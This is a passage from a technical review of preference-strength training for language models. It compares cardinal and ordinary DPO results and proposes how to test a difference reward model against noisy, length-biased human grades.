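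In 401 such cases, cardinal DPO gave more weight to the labeller's preferred model 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3% of the time. The difference of 7.0 percentage points has a standard error of 1.4. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO made a correct choice 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. Either choice counted as correct if the labeller thought the models equally good, so these last two figures add up to more than 100%.

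This experiment tests the trade-off that preference strength is supposed to settle, and the same person supplied both kinds of judgement. However, labellers who had just entered three values may have added them up before choosing a model. The researchers also tried several small versions of the experiment and expanded this one because its early results were promising, so the gain may be somewhat smaller in a new test.

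A second experiment used a reward model in place of the person. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact gaps between the reward model's scores, while ordinary DPO learned only which response scored higher. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage came mainly from pairs with medium and large gaps. Unlike human labels, these strength labels had no errors and matched the evaluation exactly, so the result shows how much strength labels can help under ideal conditions.

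The third experiment trained 7-billion-parameter models on CardinalPrefs itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of the difference between the two responses in each held-out pair and classified the difference as one of substance or style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Accuracy weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
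| Accuracy on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal DPO concentrates on the pairs that matter most. The pattern fits that conclusion, but an accuracy of 51% is hardly better than guessing. Neither model's gaps can have followed the stated values closely, which makes it more likely that scale explains much of the 56% reduction in error. Accuracy also varied widely with the constant $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.01, cardinal DPO reached 65% and ordinary DPO 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, both fell to 34%, well below chance. Whitfill and Slocum don't report the number of held-out pairs, and the two style figures are consistent with a sample of only nine.

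The reported increase of almost 55% in Arena-Hard wins is a difference of about 30 wins to 19 on 500 prompts, which could be due to chance. The two models scored within half a point of each other on TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval, three benchmarks with objective answers.

Accuracy weighted by stated value is still useful, because mistakes on important pairs matter more. But it only tests whether a model predicts which response is preferred, so models P and Q would both score 100%.

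### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Even a perfect prediction of preference strength would not match human grades exactly, because the grades contain errors. Write a grade as $h = t + e$, where $t$ is the average grade that many people would give the pair and $e$ is a random error. The reliability $R$ of the grades is the share of their variance that comes from $t$. It equals the correlation to expect between two independent sets of grades for the same pairs. If the errors have nothing to do with the prediction $d$, then

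$$\operatorname{Corr}(d,h) = \sqrt{R}\;\operatorname{Corr}(d,t).$$

The correlation between the predictions and the error-free grades is at most 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{R}$, except by chance in a small sample. If the reliability $R$ is 0.49, the maximum is 0.70, and an observed correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of $0.40/0.70 = 0.57$ with the error-free grades.

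Averaging the grades of several people raises the ceiling, because it reduces the variance of the errors.

| Graders per pair | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A reliability of 0.49 is realistic for single grades. The raw grades in HelpSteer2-Preference had a weighted kappa of 0.489, which is close to the reliability $R$ if annotators use the scale in the same way. Using the kappas after filtering would make the ceiling too high.

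Signed grades can also give a misleading ceiling for a test of strength, because different people's signed grades correlate highly even if they agree only on which response is better. A tester therefore needs to measure how well people agree on the sizes of the grades, for example by splitting the graders into two groups and correlating the sizes of the groups' average grades.

The grades are averaged before the sign is dropped, and this order matters. If two responses are equally good and every grader has to choose between 1 and −1, each grade has a size of 1, but the average of many grades is close to zero, which is the right answer.

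Reliable grades can still be biased. If all the graders overvalue long responses, they will agree more, and a difference model with the same bias will follow their grades closely. Tests therefore need to control for length and style even when the ceiling is high.

### A test for a difference model

A test of predicted strength needs held-out pairs of responses that at least five people have graded independently. It should include the ties and disputed pairs that developers often filter out. With 1,000 pairs, a correlation of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.03. That is precise enough to show whether the model predicts strength at all, but not to distinguish between two models whose correlations differ by 0.02.

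HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues designed for training, is a useful starting point because it has several grades per pair and includes near ties. However, it lacks the disputed pairs. A tester should calculate correlations separately for each company that managed annotators, so that differences in grading habits aren't mistaken for differences in preference strength.

Both the people and the model should see the responses in both orders. In the code pairs of HelpSteer3-Preference, the average signed grade was 0.13 points towards the first response. This is small, but with 8,857 pairs it is about six standard errors from zero. The annotators may have favoured the first position, or better responses may have appeared there more often. The model's two outputs for each pair give the order-averaged prediction to test and the position bias.

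The next step is to separate quality from style. RM-Bench does this by writing each response in three versions, one concise, one longer, and one longer with headings, bold text and lists. When both responses were concise, the English reward model of Wang, Zeng and colleagues picked the correct one 84.6% of the time. When only the incorrect one was long, this fell to 59.8%. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

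A tester can vary a response's length or formatting, record how much the difference model's prediction changes, and have people grade each version again. New grades are necessary because people may value the extra detail in a longer version. If predictions still correlate with the strength of human preferences among pairs matched for length and formatting, differences in those features can't explain the correlation.

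Where matching is impossible, a partial correlation can remove the linear effect of a spurious feature $z$, such as the number of extra words in the response that people preferred. With that response first in every pair, the formula is

$$r_{dh\cdot z} = \frac{r_{dh} - r_{dz}\,r_{hz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{dz}^2)(1-r_{hz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that predictions have a correlation of 0.40 with the strength of human preferences and 0.60 with extra length, and that preference strength has a correlation of 0.50 with extra length. Controlling for length reduces the correlation between predictions and preference strength to 0.14, so most of the original correlation comes from length. This correction also removes any real value that comes with length, so a test should use both the partial correlation and the matched pairs.

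Training compares pairs from different prompts, so the test should too. Peng, Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on single scores, using 948 responses to different prompts. They measured how often a response that satisfied its user scored higher than one that did not, and reported that their model significantly outperformed conventional reward models. But that test depends on whether scores for different prompts have a common zero, while a difference model requires only a common unit.

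Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt experiment could test whether a difference model's predictions use the same unit across prompts. A tester would add up the predicted differences on the three prompts and check whether the total favours the model that the labeller preferred. Ordinary DPO, which ignores strength, agreed with the labeller in 83.3% of cases, and using people's stated values raised this to 90.3%. A difference model that adds no information beyond binary labels should score close to 83.3%, and one that predicts strength as well as people can state it should approach 90.3%.

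Every part of the test should also include a reward model trained on the same labels. Otherwise, a good result would not show that reading both responses together helps predict strength.

### What the difference model's own tests covered

Several studies have carried out parts of this test, but none applied all of it to a difference model. Kaufmann and colleagues compared predicted sizes with true values, but only in simulations. Whitfill and Slocum had values from people, but only one label per pair and an uncertain scale. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of four AI models with those of human experts on videos of robots at work. Direct comparisons matched the experts' rankings more closely than separate scores did. However, these comparisons were labelled only as win, lose or tie, so there was no predicted size to test.

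Wang and colleagues justify weighting pairs by assuming that a reward model can "pinpoint essential differences from minor mistakes". They tested whether the difference model predicts the preferred response and whether the weights it gives to pairs improve a language model, but they did not compare its outputs with human judgements of preference strength. They also did not report how much position bias remained after training, whether predictions depended on response length, or whether a given output meant the same improvement on different prompts.

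Their human evaluation, which used three students as judges, could have provided a rough first check. Running the difference model on the same answers would have shown whether its outputs were larger when all three students preferred the same answer than when they were split or saw a tie. Agreement is an imperfect measure of preference strength, but a model whose outputs did not rise with agreement would be a poor source of pair weights.
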